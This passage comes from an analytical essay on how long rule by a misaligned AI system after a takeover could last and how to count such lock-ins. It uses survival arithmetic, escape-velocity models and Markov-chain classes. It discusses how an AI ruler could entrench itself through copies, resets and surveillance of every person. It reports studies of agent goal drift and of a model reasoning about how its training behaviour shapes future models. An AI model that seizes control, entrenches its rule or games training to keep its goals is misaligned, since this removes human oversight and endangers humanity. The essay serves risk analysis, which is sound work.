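The same test may show that a box is already too coarse. Using the table means assuming that the next century depends only on the current state, not on how the world got there or how long it has been there. But the system might still need human labour in some of the worlds in H and not in others. The chance of extinction within a century might be 2% in the first group and 18% in the second. The 10% in the table would then be the average for an even mixture of the two, and it would mislead anyone who knows which kind of world they are in. Splitting H by whether the system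 needs human labour would fix this, but it would add a fifth state and more numbers to guess. Such splitting could continue all the way down to the microstate, so the analyst has to stop where further detail would no longer change the answer by much.

### Survival, capacity and agency

The four letters classify whole worlds, but they don't specify what to look for in order to tell the worlds apart. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a state with three quantities:

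- **Biological survival.** Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it, and so would one that left a few survivors unable to have children, although extinction might then follow.
- **Civilisational capacity.** This covers the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that a civilisation runs on. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no universal threshold for its collapse. Whoever applies the idea has to say which functions matter, measure their loss, and decide what would count as restoring enough of them.
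- **Human agency.** This is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It runs from 0 to 1, but only to show which direction is which, since nobody has calibrated the scale.

The three features can vary independently. A large, healthy and prosperous population could have no influence over its future, while a small group of survivors could keep a good deal. The features also don't add up to a score for how bad a state is. The following descriptions apply them to the running case.

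| State | Biological survival | Civilisational capacity | Human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Yes | Probably high | Substantial |
| T | Yes | High or low | Little or none |
| H | Yes | High or low | Little or none |
| X | No | None | None |

The rows for T and H are identical. Capacity doesn't separate them, because a kind ruler might keep people in idle comfort while their skills decayed, and a cruel one might force them to keep the factories running. Agency separates them only if the kinder ruler lets people decide local matters and the scale includes those decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open which decisions it should include. Their three quantities suit their purpose, which is to distinguish three kinds of permanent loss. An analyst who cares how the survivors live has to add a fourth quantity, such as health, freedom of movement or freedom from pain, and set a threshold on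 it that divides T from H.

The threshold also has to handle mixed worlds, such as one where a system might keep half of humanity in comfort and the other half in cages. One option is to define T as the worlds in which at least 90% of people live above the chosen standard, and to put every other world with living humans under AI rule in H. The 90% cutoff is arbitrary, but it leaves no such world unclassified. If mixed worlds are likely and matter a great deal, they should have their own category.

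#### Why a description cannot show that a state is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that however carefully an analyst fills in these quantities, the description cannot establish by itself that a loss is irreversible. For example, the three quantities could be the same a month after two different takeovers, with the system commanding the armies and the surviving humans having no say in anything. In one world, the system's computers still run on a power grid that human engineers maintain, which gives humans a possible way back. Humans have no such opening in the other, because the system has its own power stations and robots to repair them.

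In the diagram, permanence depends on the arrows out of a box, but the three quantities describe only what is in the box. A complete microstate, combined with the laws that govern how the world changes, would fix the chance of escape, which is why Greaves and MacAskill include "the dynamics of the universe" in their definition. No analyst has a complete microstate, so the evidence about ways out has to come from other sources, such as an account of what the system depends on and who could take that away.

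A long period without recovery does not by itself show that a loss of control is irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that if humans have not regained control after a hundred years, the analyst report only that there was no recovery in that time. To call the loss irreversible, the analyst also has to explain why realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

They also distinguish low agency from a low chance of regaining it. A patient under anaesthetic has almost no agency but an excellent chance of getting it back. Early in a takeover, humans could likewise have almost no influence but a fair chance of recovering it.

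### How much change to tolerate

A ruler that lasts a million years will change in some respects, so the description has to say how much it may change and still count as the same ruler. The error bounds in the interval test set this limit. The essay *what is lock in*, from Formation Research, gives the Great Wall of China (which it dates back 2,600 years) and the pyramids of Giza (about 4,500 years) as examples of features that have stayed stable within such bounds. Some of the wall's bricks have surely moved, but if only 0.1% of its parts have shifted or changed, people still call it the same wall. The essay leaves the bounds to be set case by case, because no single value seems to suit every study.

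The description should state the starting point from which change is measured, because small changes can add up to a complete replacement. Suppose the system rewrites 0.1% of its code every century, never the same part twice. Each version is almost identical to the one before, yet after 1,000 centuries none of the original code remains. That is 100,000 years, a tenth of a one-million-year horizon. A footnote in the essay raises a similar problem, the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank one at a time. The footnote sets the problem aside because the bounds will probably never be wide enough for it to arise, but this is right only if every measurement is compared with the original rather than with the previous one.

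The description should also specify which kind of change counts. Greaves and MacAskill point out that software can outlast any piece of hardware by copying itself, so under a test based on the system's physical parts, the ruler would count as gone while it was still in charge. A test based on code has the same fault, as the rewriting example shows. For the feature "the system rules", the test should be whether anyone other than the system, its copies and the successors it appoints can overrule it. The system's goals are a separate feature, and they might drift while it stayed in control.

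Some features are hard to observe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, for example, uses a loss of diversity within a group as the sign that a belief has become entrenched. Researchers can measure this loss, but a group might lose its diversity and later change its mind together, so the measure detects agreement better than permanence. The Formation Research essay suggests using people's own reports as a proxy for subjective experience. In the running case, these reports would be a poor guide to how well people live, because the system might have altered their preferences or might punish complaints. Measures of life expectancy, nutrition and freedom to move would be harder to distort, though they would miss some kinds of misery.

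### A template for one entry

An entry should give the locked feature, the horizon and its threshold, who or what could end the state, and the variation the state allows. The table gives all four for the running case, using the same invented horizon and threshold as before.

| Item | Entry for the running case |
|---|---|
| Locked feature | The system that took over, together with its copies and the successors it appoints, can overrule anyone else on any matter, wherever humans live or used to live |
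| Tolerated variation | Treatment of humans, good or bad (T or H); the number of humans, down to zero (X); the system's hardware, code, methods and goals; any power it lends to humans and can take back |
| Who or what could end it | The system itself, by giving up control; a stronger rival, such as another AI system or an alien civilisation; an accident or natural disaster that destroys every copy. Surviving humans could not |
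| Horizon | One million years, with at least a 95% chance of lasting throughout, by the informed observer's reckoning |

The time horizon has to be a number. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post by the founder of Formation Research, defines lock-in as stability for centuries, millennia or longer, and calls its own definition "a bit vague". Rule that lasted 300 years would meet this definition, but it would be too short for the entry above by a factor of more than 3,000.

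Unlike a description of the state, the third item requires the analyst to list the possible ways out, so a reader who thinks the list is incomplete can see what to dispute. Someone might object, for instance, that human engineers would keep control of the power grid for decades. If that is right, the last sentence of the item is false at first and becomes true only later.

A good way to test an entry is to have another analyst use it to classify some difficult worlds. The world in which human governors run the cities and the system steps in once a decade falls inside this entry, because the system can overrule them at any time. If the system gave Mars to the humans and could never take it back, that world would fall outside, even if life on Earth went on as before. A world in which the system kept control but came to care deeply about human welfare would still fall inside, although nobody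 would still call the system misaligned. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable probably cares more about the ruler's values than about who rules, and would be better served by an entry with the ruler's goals as the locked feature.

The hardest case may be a system that splits into two copies with opposed aims, neither of which can overrule the other. This world still fits the entry because the first item includes the word "together", and the two copies jointly have the final say over everyone else. Without that word, the split would count as the end of the state, and the state would be less likely to last a million years, even though humans would have no more say than before.

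## Judging when a lock-in begins and how long it would last

The entry for the running case requires at least a 95% chance that the system's rule will last a million years. To judge whether the case qualifies, an analyst needs a starting date and an estimate of the chance that the rule will end in any given century. Estimating the duration first is easier because the arithmetic also helps determine the starting date.

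### Survival at a constant exit rate

Suppose a state has the same chance h of ending in every century, whatever has happened before. It survives n centuries with probability (1 − h)ⁿ and lasts 1/h centuries on average.

At a constant exit rate of 1% per century, a lock-in state would last 10,000 years on average. A few very long survivals pull that average up, so half of all such states would end within 6,900 years and only 37% would reach the average. The chance of lasting a million years (10,000 centuries) is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. People living under such a regime might still think it immovable, because it has a 99% chance of outlasting the century.

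The same formula gives the exit rate needed for a lock-in to last a given time. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, h must be about 0.0000105, or 1 in 95,000 per century. The 95% threshold in the running case requires a rate of about 1 in 195,000.

| Chance of ending per century | Average duration | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 37% | Practically zero |
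| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 95,000 | 9.5 million years | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 195,000 | 19.5 million years | 99.95% | 95% |

The second row concerns the zeros in the transition table for the four states. If the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of handing power back, its rule would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Its rule would therefore fail the entry's test, but it would pass easily if the horizon were ten thousand years.

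When several independent things could end a state, their exit rates add up, as long as each is small. If a rival, an accident and a voluntary surrender each had a 1 in 195,000 chance per century of ending the state, its chance of lasting a million years would be 0.95³, or about 86%. The largest rate matters most, so removing a minor cause of collapse hardly extends the state's expected life. Death is certain to end a dictator's rule, for example, but something else usually ends it first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought report cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

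### Tarsney's model of cancelling events

Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a constant rate to test the objection that the effects of present choices fade over time. In his model, an action raises the probability that the world is in a target state at t = 0, which he sets 1,000 years from now. His example of a target state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation in the part of the universe we could reach. The action makes a difference until the first "exogenous nullifying event", which can be negative or positive. A negative event, such as a self-destructive war, takes the world out of the target state. A positive event, such as the evolution of another intelligent species, puts the world into the target state if it wasn't already there. After either kind, the world's state no longer depends on its state at t = 0.

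If r is the expected number of these events per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). This is the same survival curve as before, in continuous time. The rate r and the chance a of at least one event in a year are related by r = −ln(1 − a), and they are almost equal when small: a rate of 0.01 corresponds to a chance of 0.00995. In simplified notation, the expected value of the action is

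p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the added probability of being in the target state at t = 0, and v(t) is how much better that state is than the alternative in year t. The integral runs until the universe can no longer support intelligent life.

The rate r works like a discount rate. If v stayed constant and there were no final date, the integral would equal v/r, so dividing r by ten would make the action worth ten times as much. In Tarsney's main version, civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed, and v grows roughly as the cube of time. The integral is then roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so the same reduction in r would multiply the value by about ten thousand. Tarsney calls r both the most consequential of his parameters and the hardest to estimate.

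The rate r is not the exit rate of a lock-in state, because it also includes the positive events. In the running case, if the target state is a world without AI rule, a takeover that happened later anyway would cancel the benefit of preventing an earlier one. The invented transition table gave open human government a 10% chance per century of losing control, so preventing one takeover would make a difference for about ten centuries on average, even if the system's rule would have lasted twenty million years. The exit rate is enough to estimate how long a state lasts, but deciding whether to prevent that state also requires the rate at which the world would enter it later.

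#### Uncertainty about the rate

Tarsney holds r constant partly for simplicity and partly to keep his assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. He grants that the danger may fall once civilisation spreads to other stars. But he points out that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined engineered pathogens or artificial superintelligence, so our failure to imagine what might destroy a future civilisation is only weak evidence that it would be safe.

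Even if the true exit rate is constant, an analyst who doesn't know it should calculate the chance of survival under each candidate rate and then average the results. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 195,000 per century, the chance that the lock-in survives a million years is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Averaging the rates first would give an exit rate of about 0.5% per century, which would make survival for that long practically impossible.

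The regime's survival is also evidence about its exit rate. If it lasted 50,000 years, the analyst should become more than 99% confident in the lower rate, since a regime with the higher one would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. The analyst's estimate of the exit rate therefore falls as the regime survives, even though the real rate never changes. The 48% reflects only the analyst's ignorance, as with the institution whose safeguard either works or doesn't.

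### Lock-in escape velocity

A new regime is unlikely to have a constant exit rate. Its enemies may still be armed and its methods untested, but it can use its time in power to make itself more secure. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who are secure for only ten years, but who use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20. During those 20 years, they secure another 40. If this pattern continues, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

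Whether the process works depends on how fast the danger falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period of rule is twice as long as the one before and the chance of losing power in the first period is 10%. This chance could halve each period, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, or it could stay at 10%.

| Years since taking power | Still in power if the chance halves | Still in power if the chance stays at 10% |
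|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 86% | 81% |
| 70 | 83% | 73% |
| 10,230 | 81% | 35% |
| 1.3 million | 81% | 17% |
| Without end | 81% | 0% |

In the halving version, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. This is the infinite product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which converges to a value above zero because the chances of failure have a finite sum. In the other version, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it has a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years because its periods grow so long. If we ignore the physical limits of the universe, its expected duration is infinite, so it would pass Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 test but not a test of probable persistence.

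Even if a regime's chance of falling declines every period, the regime may still be certain to fall eventually. This would happen if the chance in each period were 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), because the sum of these chances grows without limit.

The halving version is more demanding than it may seem. Each period is twice as long as the last, so halving the chance of exit per period means cutting the chance per year to a quarter. By the tenth period, which starts after about 5,000 years, the exit rate would have to be about 1 in 260,000 per century. The rate can fall that far only if the regime can remove nearly every cause of its own collapse. Escape velocity therefore describes how a ruler could reach a very low exit rate but gives no independent reason to think that such a rate is achievable.

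Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a lock-in would be easier to start gradually. The rulers would not have to bear the whole burden of stability at once, have all the technology at the beginning, or decide immediately what to preserve. A group unsure of its values might first make society stable in other ways and settle the values over centuries. Karnofsky adds on Cold Takes that societies that reject lock-in keep getting new chances to choose it, while a society that wants it could make it last indefinitely within a few years.

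The table also shows how to date a lock-in. When the regime in the halving version takes power, an observer who knows these chances gives it an 81% probability of lasting a million years. That probability rises to 90% if the regime survives ten years and 95% if it survives 30. The lock-in therefore begins 30 years after the seizure of power under the threshold in the running case, but would begin after ten years under a threshold of 90%.

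MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He even thinks it possible that the American Founding Fathers have already caused some of their values to persist for an extremely long time, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces. He may be right about the cause, but the eighteenth century would be a strange date for the lock-in, because even a very well-informed observer at the time could hardly have given those values a 95% chance of lasting a million years.

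### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

A lock-in that begins with a sudden takeover has an obvious start date. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock starts a cascade of failures from which civilisation can't recover.

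On the accumulative path, the final collapse is the most visible event but may be the least important. Suppose that a large shock, such as a major bank failure, happens once a year. At first each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible collapse, but decades of damage raise this to 1 in 2. Collapse within five years is then 97% likely, although nothing has collapsed yet. An analyst should use the date of the collapse to mark when the world entered the final state, but look to the preceding decades to determine when people could still have prevented it.

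The earlier date is hard to estimate because societies may react. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who notice the damage may organise against it, and governments may reverse course. The fragile condition therefore has an exit rate to safety as well as one to collapse, and an analyst who leaves out the first will date the point of no return too early. The criticism doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and it is weaker where people come to depend on the systems that are displacing them. It also applies to gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly replace humans in the economy, culture and government. That scenario is closer to the running case than Kasirzadeh's because it ends with AI systems in control rather than in general collapse.

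Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook on loss of control for policymakers, describe an intermediate condition that they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as a malfunction, either misalignment or an ordinary fault, triggers it. They call the loss "suspended" if it is going to happen but hasn't yet, for example because the system is still accumulating resources or because safeguards are holding it back. People might not know that they were in this state or what was keeping them safe.

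Suspended loss of control is not yet a lock-in, because humans can still withdraw permissions or strengthen the safeguards. Stix and her colleagues nevertheless think it highly unlikely that society could stay vulnerable without eventually facing a loss of control, since every deployment of a system brings another chance of one. This reasoning is sound if the chance of a catalyst stays above some fixed level. But, as with escape velocity, if people improved the safeguards quickly enough for the chances of failure to have a finite sum, the suspension might never end. Stix and her colleagues recommend keeping the loss of control in perennial suspension, which depends on something like this being possible.

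The entry for the running case could therefore give two dates. The state begins when nobody can overrule the system, and the lock-in begins when the observer's probability that the system's rule will last a million years reaches 95%. If the system seized the armies but depended on human engineers for electricity for another 30 years, those dates could be decades apart, and surviving humans might have their last real chance to regain control in the years between them.

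### Why AI rule might last

Past rulers had little chance of meeting a threshold like this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years when Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their allies destroyed it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) sorts the causes of such failures into foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion, and argues that AI could weaken all four.

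Part of their case is that a ruler's goals could survive as digital data, which error correction can protect almost perfectly. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added, so an institution can make it tiny with a modest number of copies. A system can protect computation in a similar way, by repeating each step on several machines and passing on the most common result.

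Error correction assumes that faults are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages every digit at once. If copies of the software, and of everything needed to rebuild, are kept in many distant places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. The Forethought paper cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. An AI civilisation would need to be about 20 times safer than that to meet the 95% threshold. This seems plausible, because biological pandemics would not affect it and it could run on nuclear power or stored energy during years when dust from an impact or an eruption blocked the sun.

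Preserving a goal is easier than keeping an AI system faithful to it while the system operates. The system has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest frequent resets. When a difficult case arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it only the information needed for the case, and ask for its judgement. To guard against a slanted briefing, the institution could start many copies, give each the facts and arguments in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. It could also use versions that had learned less to supervise those that had learned more.

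The last part of the argument is dominance. A ruler with uncontested military and economic power could run enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber humans, and could assign one to watch each person if necessary. The ruler would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping into unclaimed parts of space and building their own civilisation there.

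Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this argument for institutions whose designers know how to give AI systems the goals they intend. They explicitly set aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their points about copies, natural disasters and dominance also apply to a misaligned AI ruler, but their argument about stable goals applies less well. A system that acquired its goals by accident may have confused or conflicting ones, and it would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a more capable successor. It could avoid that problem by copying itself exactly and never improving itself, but it would then have to make sure that nobody else built anything better.

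### What could end it

Finnveden and his co-authors find value drift the hardest internal danger to rule out. Error correction ensures that a computer processes its data correctly, but correct processing of new information can still change a system's goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI system's values are too, nobody can be confident that learning won't change them.

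A related danger is that the concepts in a goal may change their meaning. Suppose the system's goal is to keep a certain number of humans alive. After it learns to run copies of human minds on computers, it has to decide whether a copy counts as a human. It might decide that copies count and stop protecting biological humans, or decide that they don't and go on as before. Neither answer obviously contradicts the original goal. Resets help only a little, because the original version never considered the question. A very cautious ruler could forbid the research that raises such questions, or halt technological progress altogether. That might work for a million years, but over billions of years it could be fatal, because a civilisation that never learned to leave the Earth would die with it.

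A ruling system could also lose power through its own random choices, even if its goals stayed fixed. Rational agents sometimes have reason to choose at random, for instance to stop an opponent from predicting them. If these choices carried a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of ending the system's rule, it would have about a 10% chance of losing power within a million years, enough by itself to fail the 95% test. A system that wanted to keep power would try to rule out such actions, but it would first have to recognise them.

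These internal changes might alter the ruler's goals without ending its rule, so they affect both how many lock-ins to count and how long each would last. A successful rival, by contrast, would end the rule. Karnofsky thinks competition is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, because governments with advanced technology could still attack one another. But competition might still disappear if the first power to develop advanced AI gained an insurmountable lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Finnveden and his co-authors are mainly unsure about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage where one system controls everything than where power is dispersed.

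They make an exception for aliens, who might already be stronger than any civilisation from Earth when the two met. Precautions on Earth could do little about that. Any ruler's control would end when usable energy ran out, but that would happen far beyond a million-year horizon.

*AGI and Lock-in* treats its arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, and its argument about keeping AI systems aligned as somewhat less certain. It finds no credible objection to total stability, but it also has no argument that rules out every source of drift. It is especially confident that a civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years, because the civilisation could stagnate completely. Leaving aliens aside, the paper considers it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and gives the feasibility of this a probability of at least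 20%.

These judgements are about what is feasible for an actor that wants stability and invests in it. They don't cover whether a misaligned system would want to rule forever, and an analyst can't convert them directly into an exit rate. If an analyst thought it 80% likely that the system could achieve near-perfect stability and 70% likely that it would try, the probability of very long rule by this route would be 56%, well below the threshold in the entry.

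### Evidence from language models

Researchers have begun to measure whether current AI systems keep to their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents (AI systems that act through software tools) in charge of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. Each agent received a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, it then read news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to change its goal.

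The drift score was the difference between the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure and the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. With an ordinary statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to maximise profit. All four models drifted to some degree. A more forceful instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced the drift significantly, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

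Arike and colleagues also told some agents to temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to their main one. The longer an agent spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted from the main goal afterwards. A ruling system might change in a similar way, seeking power for some other purpose at first and later for its own sake. However, the researchers found evidence for a simpler explanation of the agents' drift. As the record of past actions grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained.

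These models were already old by 2026. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents were much better at resisting pressure in the same kind of simulation, but often adopted the drift when the researchers started them with a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted. The same could happen under the proposal to reset a system to its original version. A fresh copy has to learn about the present somehow, and if it learns from its predecessors' records, it may pick up their errors. Giving many copies different summaries would help only if the summaries did not all contain the same drift.

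*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in routine tests reviewed for Apollo Research, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make it more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training. A system with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that its developers would leave those goals intact.

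GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit grew out of the model's elaborate reasoning about how to get rewards during training. Their examples show that a current model can think about preserving its goals, which is one ability a stable ruler would probably need. The examples don't show that such attempts succeed, or that the model would try to preserve the same goals in every situation.

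We can infer little from either kind of evidence about a system that rules the world. The trading agents got their goals from written instructions and had no supervisors, resets or backup copies, so their failures may exaggerate how much a well-defended ruling system would drift. Their successes are also weak evidence of long-term stability, because 30 simulated quarters is only seven and a half years. GLM-5.3 was reasoning about training that people controlled, whereas a ruling system would control its own training.

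Better experiments would still face a statistical limit. If a system never fails during N centuries of testing, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that its exit rate is below about 3/N per century. Establishing a rate below 1 in 195,000 per century would therefore take about 585,000 centuries of testing without a failure. Running a million copies in parallel would shorten this to about 60 years, but only if the copies failed independently and the tests included everything that might go wrong in a million years.

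The analyst therefore has to estimate the exit rate for the running case mostly from arguments about what could end the system's rule, and should enter it as a range. If the plausible rates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per century, the chance that the rule lasts a million years is between 37% and 99%, so the analyst can't yet say whether it would count as a lock-in at that horizon.

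## Deciding whether rule by a misaligned system is one lock-in or several

People who list possible AI futures disagree about how finely to divide the ones in which an AI system rules. At least four of the twelve "endgames" Herrington ranks follow a takeover: the system leaves humans better off, rules them harshly, kills them, or keeps them in conditions so bad they would prefer to die. Globaia's interactive map, *How It Could Go*, shows 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist and eight routes to a takeover. The entry for the running case uses a single state for good treatment, bad treatment and extinction.

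These lists don't necessarily contradict one another, because their compilers may be counting different things. An analyst can count rulers, sets of values, founding events, groups of conditions that lead to one another, or outcomes that people can still influence.

### Five counting rules

Counting by ruler gives one lock-in for each ruler that would keep power throughout the horizon. The entry for the running case uses this rule and treats copies and appointed successors as the same ruler. The rule is fairly easy to apply, since outsiders can often see who can overrule whom. But it gives only one lock-in even if the system's goals drift until it protects the people it once confined. Overthrow by a rival with identical goals, on the other hand, would count as a change, even though the system's subjects might never notice it.

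Counting by the ruler's values avoids both problems. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does. He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The regime's thousands of officials would then share one set of values. The rule is harder to apply because MacAskill also counts values that contain a recipe for their own revision. A system that aims to follow whatever argument persuades it keeps the same recipe even if the arguments change its other goals, so the analyst has to decide whether to count recipes or the goals they produce. The rule also can't separate good treatment from bad if the same goals lead to one at first and the other later.

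Counting by founding event gives one lock-in for each event that settles who will shape the future. This suits the contest between the United States and China for hegemony, where the victory may matter long after the winner's first government has gone. It works badly for a gradual loss of control, which has no single founding event, and it doesn't measure how many different results an event could have. Events and results are also easy to mix up. Globaia's summary of its map counts 34 futures by adding the eight routes to the 26 outcomes, even though a route and an outcome can belong to the same future.

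Counting by closed set depends only on which conditions can lead to which, not on rulers or events. *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) provides the mathematics. Two states "communicate" if the process can get from each to the other, in one step or many, and states that communicate form a class. A class that the process can never leave is an ergodic set, which is a closed set that contains no smaller one. Every finite chain has at least one ergodic set, and a process that enters one can never reach another. Under this rule, each ergodic set is a separate lock-in, and the conditions within it are phases of that lock-in.

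Applied strictly, the rule counts only one lock-in in the running case's four-state table, human extinction under AI rule (X). X is the only ergodic set because T and H can both lead to it. T would not count as a lock-in even if its chance of moving to X were one in a trillion per century. A practical version of the rule therefore needs a time horizon, so that the analyst can ignore any route the world has less than a 5% chance of taking within that time. This cutoff matches the 95% threshold in the entry.

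Finally, an analyst can count two futures as separate if something people could do today would change their relative odds. In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt mentions measures that would not stop an eventual takeover but could reduce the number of deaths along the way. If such measures also changed the odds of extinction, survival and extinction would count separately. This rule is useful to someone deciding how to spend money, but the count depends on people's options as much as on the possible futures. It would rise if researchers discovered a new way to influence the system's treatment of humans, and fall to one when the last chance to influence anything had passed, even if the possible futures had not changed.

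### The rules applied to six cases

In every case in the table, humans never regain control. "None" means that nothing of the kind the rule counts lasts through the horizon.

| Case | By ruler | By ruler's values | By founding event | By closed set | By actions today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system with fixed goals and changing policies | One | One | One | One if the policies can recur; otherwise one for each policy that could become permanent | One, unless people can influence which policies prevail |
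| One system whose goals drift | One | None, if no set of goals lasts | One | One if any goals can follow any others; otherwise one for each place where the drift could stop | One if drift erases the effect of the starting goals; otherwise several |
| Successive systems | One if each appoints the next; otherwise none | One if the goals pass down | One, the first takeover | One, if any system can follow any other | One, unless people can influence which system comes last |
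| Rivals alternating in power | None | None, unless the rivals share values | One, humanity's loss of control | One, the alternation | One, unless people can influence how long each rival rules |
| Space divided among regimes | One per regime | One per distinct set of values | One, the division | One for each division that could become permanent | One for each division that people could still bring about |
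| Humans kept alive or extinct | One | One, if the same goals could lead to either | One | One, extinction, if the survivors could die out; otherwise two | Two, if people can still affect the odds |

Counting rulers is too narrow a rule for the case of the alternating rivals. Neither rival holds power for long, so an analyst using this rule finds no lock-in, even though humans are permanently powerless. The closed-set rule works better because it treats the alternation itself as the lasting state, as it did with the cycle of boom and bust.

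Herrington suggests that a semi-aligned AI might switch between beneficial and destructive policies if it valued them about equally. Its subjects could then live through good and bad ages even though neither the ruler nor its goals had changed.

Divided space poses a different difficulty because all the regimes exist at once. Forethought's essay explains that space could stay divided if star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, since whoever held a system at the start could then keep it indefinitely. The first division might come from a race to settle, an auction or a formal allocation scheme. Even if the owners later traded some systems, the final pattern would depend heavily on the first one.

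Herrington is willing to describe a world like this as several endgames at once. This suits someone who wants to know what life is like in each place, but it can lead to double counting in a list of probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that a harsh system and a gentle one will divide the galaxy, entering 10% under "harsh rule" and another 10% under "gentle rule" would count the same future twice. The closed-set rule prevents this by classifying whole worlds, so the divided galaxy is one outcome and a different permanent division would be another.

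The count depends most on evidence when the system's goals might drift. Experiments with language models have found some drift under pressure, but they can't show how a ruling system's goals would change over thousands of years. An analyst who counts lock-ins by values therefore can't yet say whether such a system would produce one, several or none.

### Three versions of the running case

The closed-set rule gives a different answer for each of three versions of the running case, though all three start the same way. All the rates below are invented.

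#### Treatment keeps changing

Suppose that each century the system has a 10% chance of switching from treating humans well to treating them badly, and a 20% chance of switching back. Humans can neither regain control nor die out. The world can then move between these two states but can't leave them, so AI rule with surviving humans is one lock-in with changing conditions.

In the long run, the world spends two thirds of its time in T, because 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2/3. The effect of how the system first treated humans fades over time. After n centuries, the probability of good treatment is higher by 0.7ⁿ in a world that began in T than in one that began in H. After 20 centuries, that difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A campaign that persuaded the system to begin kindly would therefore help the first few generations a lot but barely affect people living 2,000 years later.

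#### Treatment is settled once

Suppose that the system decides how to treat humans soon after the takeover and never reverses the decision, and that humans survive either way. Neither T nor H leads to the other, so there are two lock-ins. The initial odds of each also hold in the long run. If the system has a two-thirds chance of choosing good treatment, a forecaster at the time of the takeover would give a two-thirds probability that humans will be treated well a million years later.

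The average share of time spent in T is two thirds in both versions. If treatment keeps changing, each world spends two thirds of its time in T. If the system settles treatment once, each world spends either all or none of its time in T, and two thirds is only the forecaster's probability that it spends all of it there. A table that reported only the average would not distinguish the two versions.

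#### Humans eventually die out

In the last version, both T and H lead to X at a rate of 0.1% per century, and only X is final. How long T and H last taken together depends on the horizon, as the table shows.

| Horizon | Chance that humans are still alive under AI rule |
|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 95% |
| 10,000 years | 90% |
| 50,000 years | 61% |
| 100,000 years | 37% |
| 1 million years | 0.005% |

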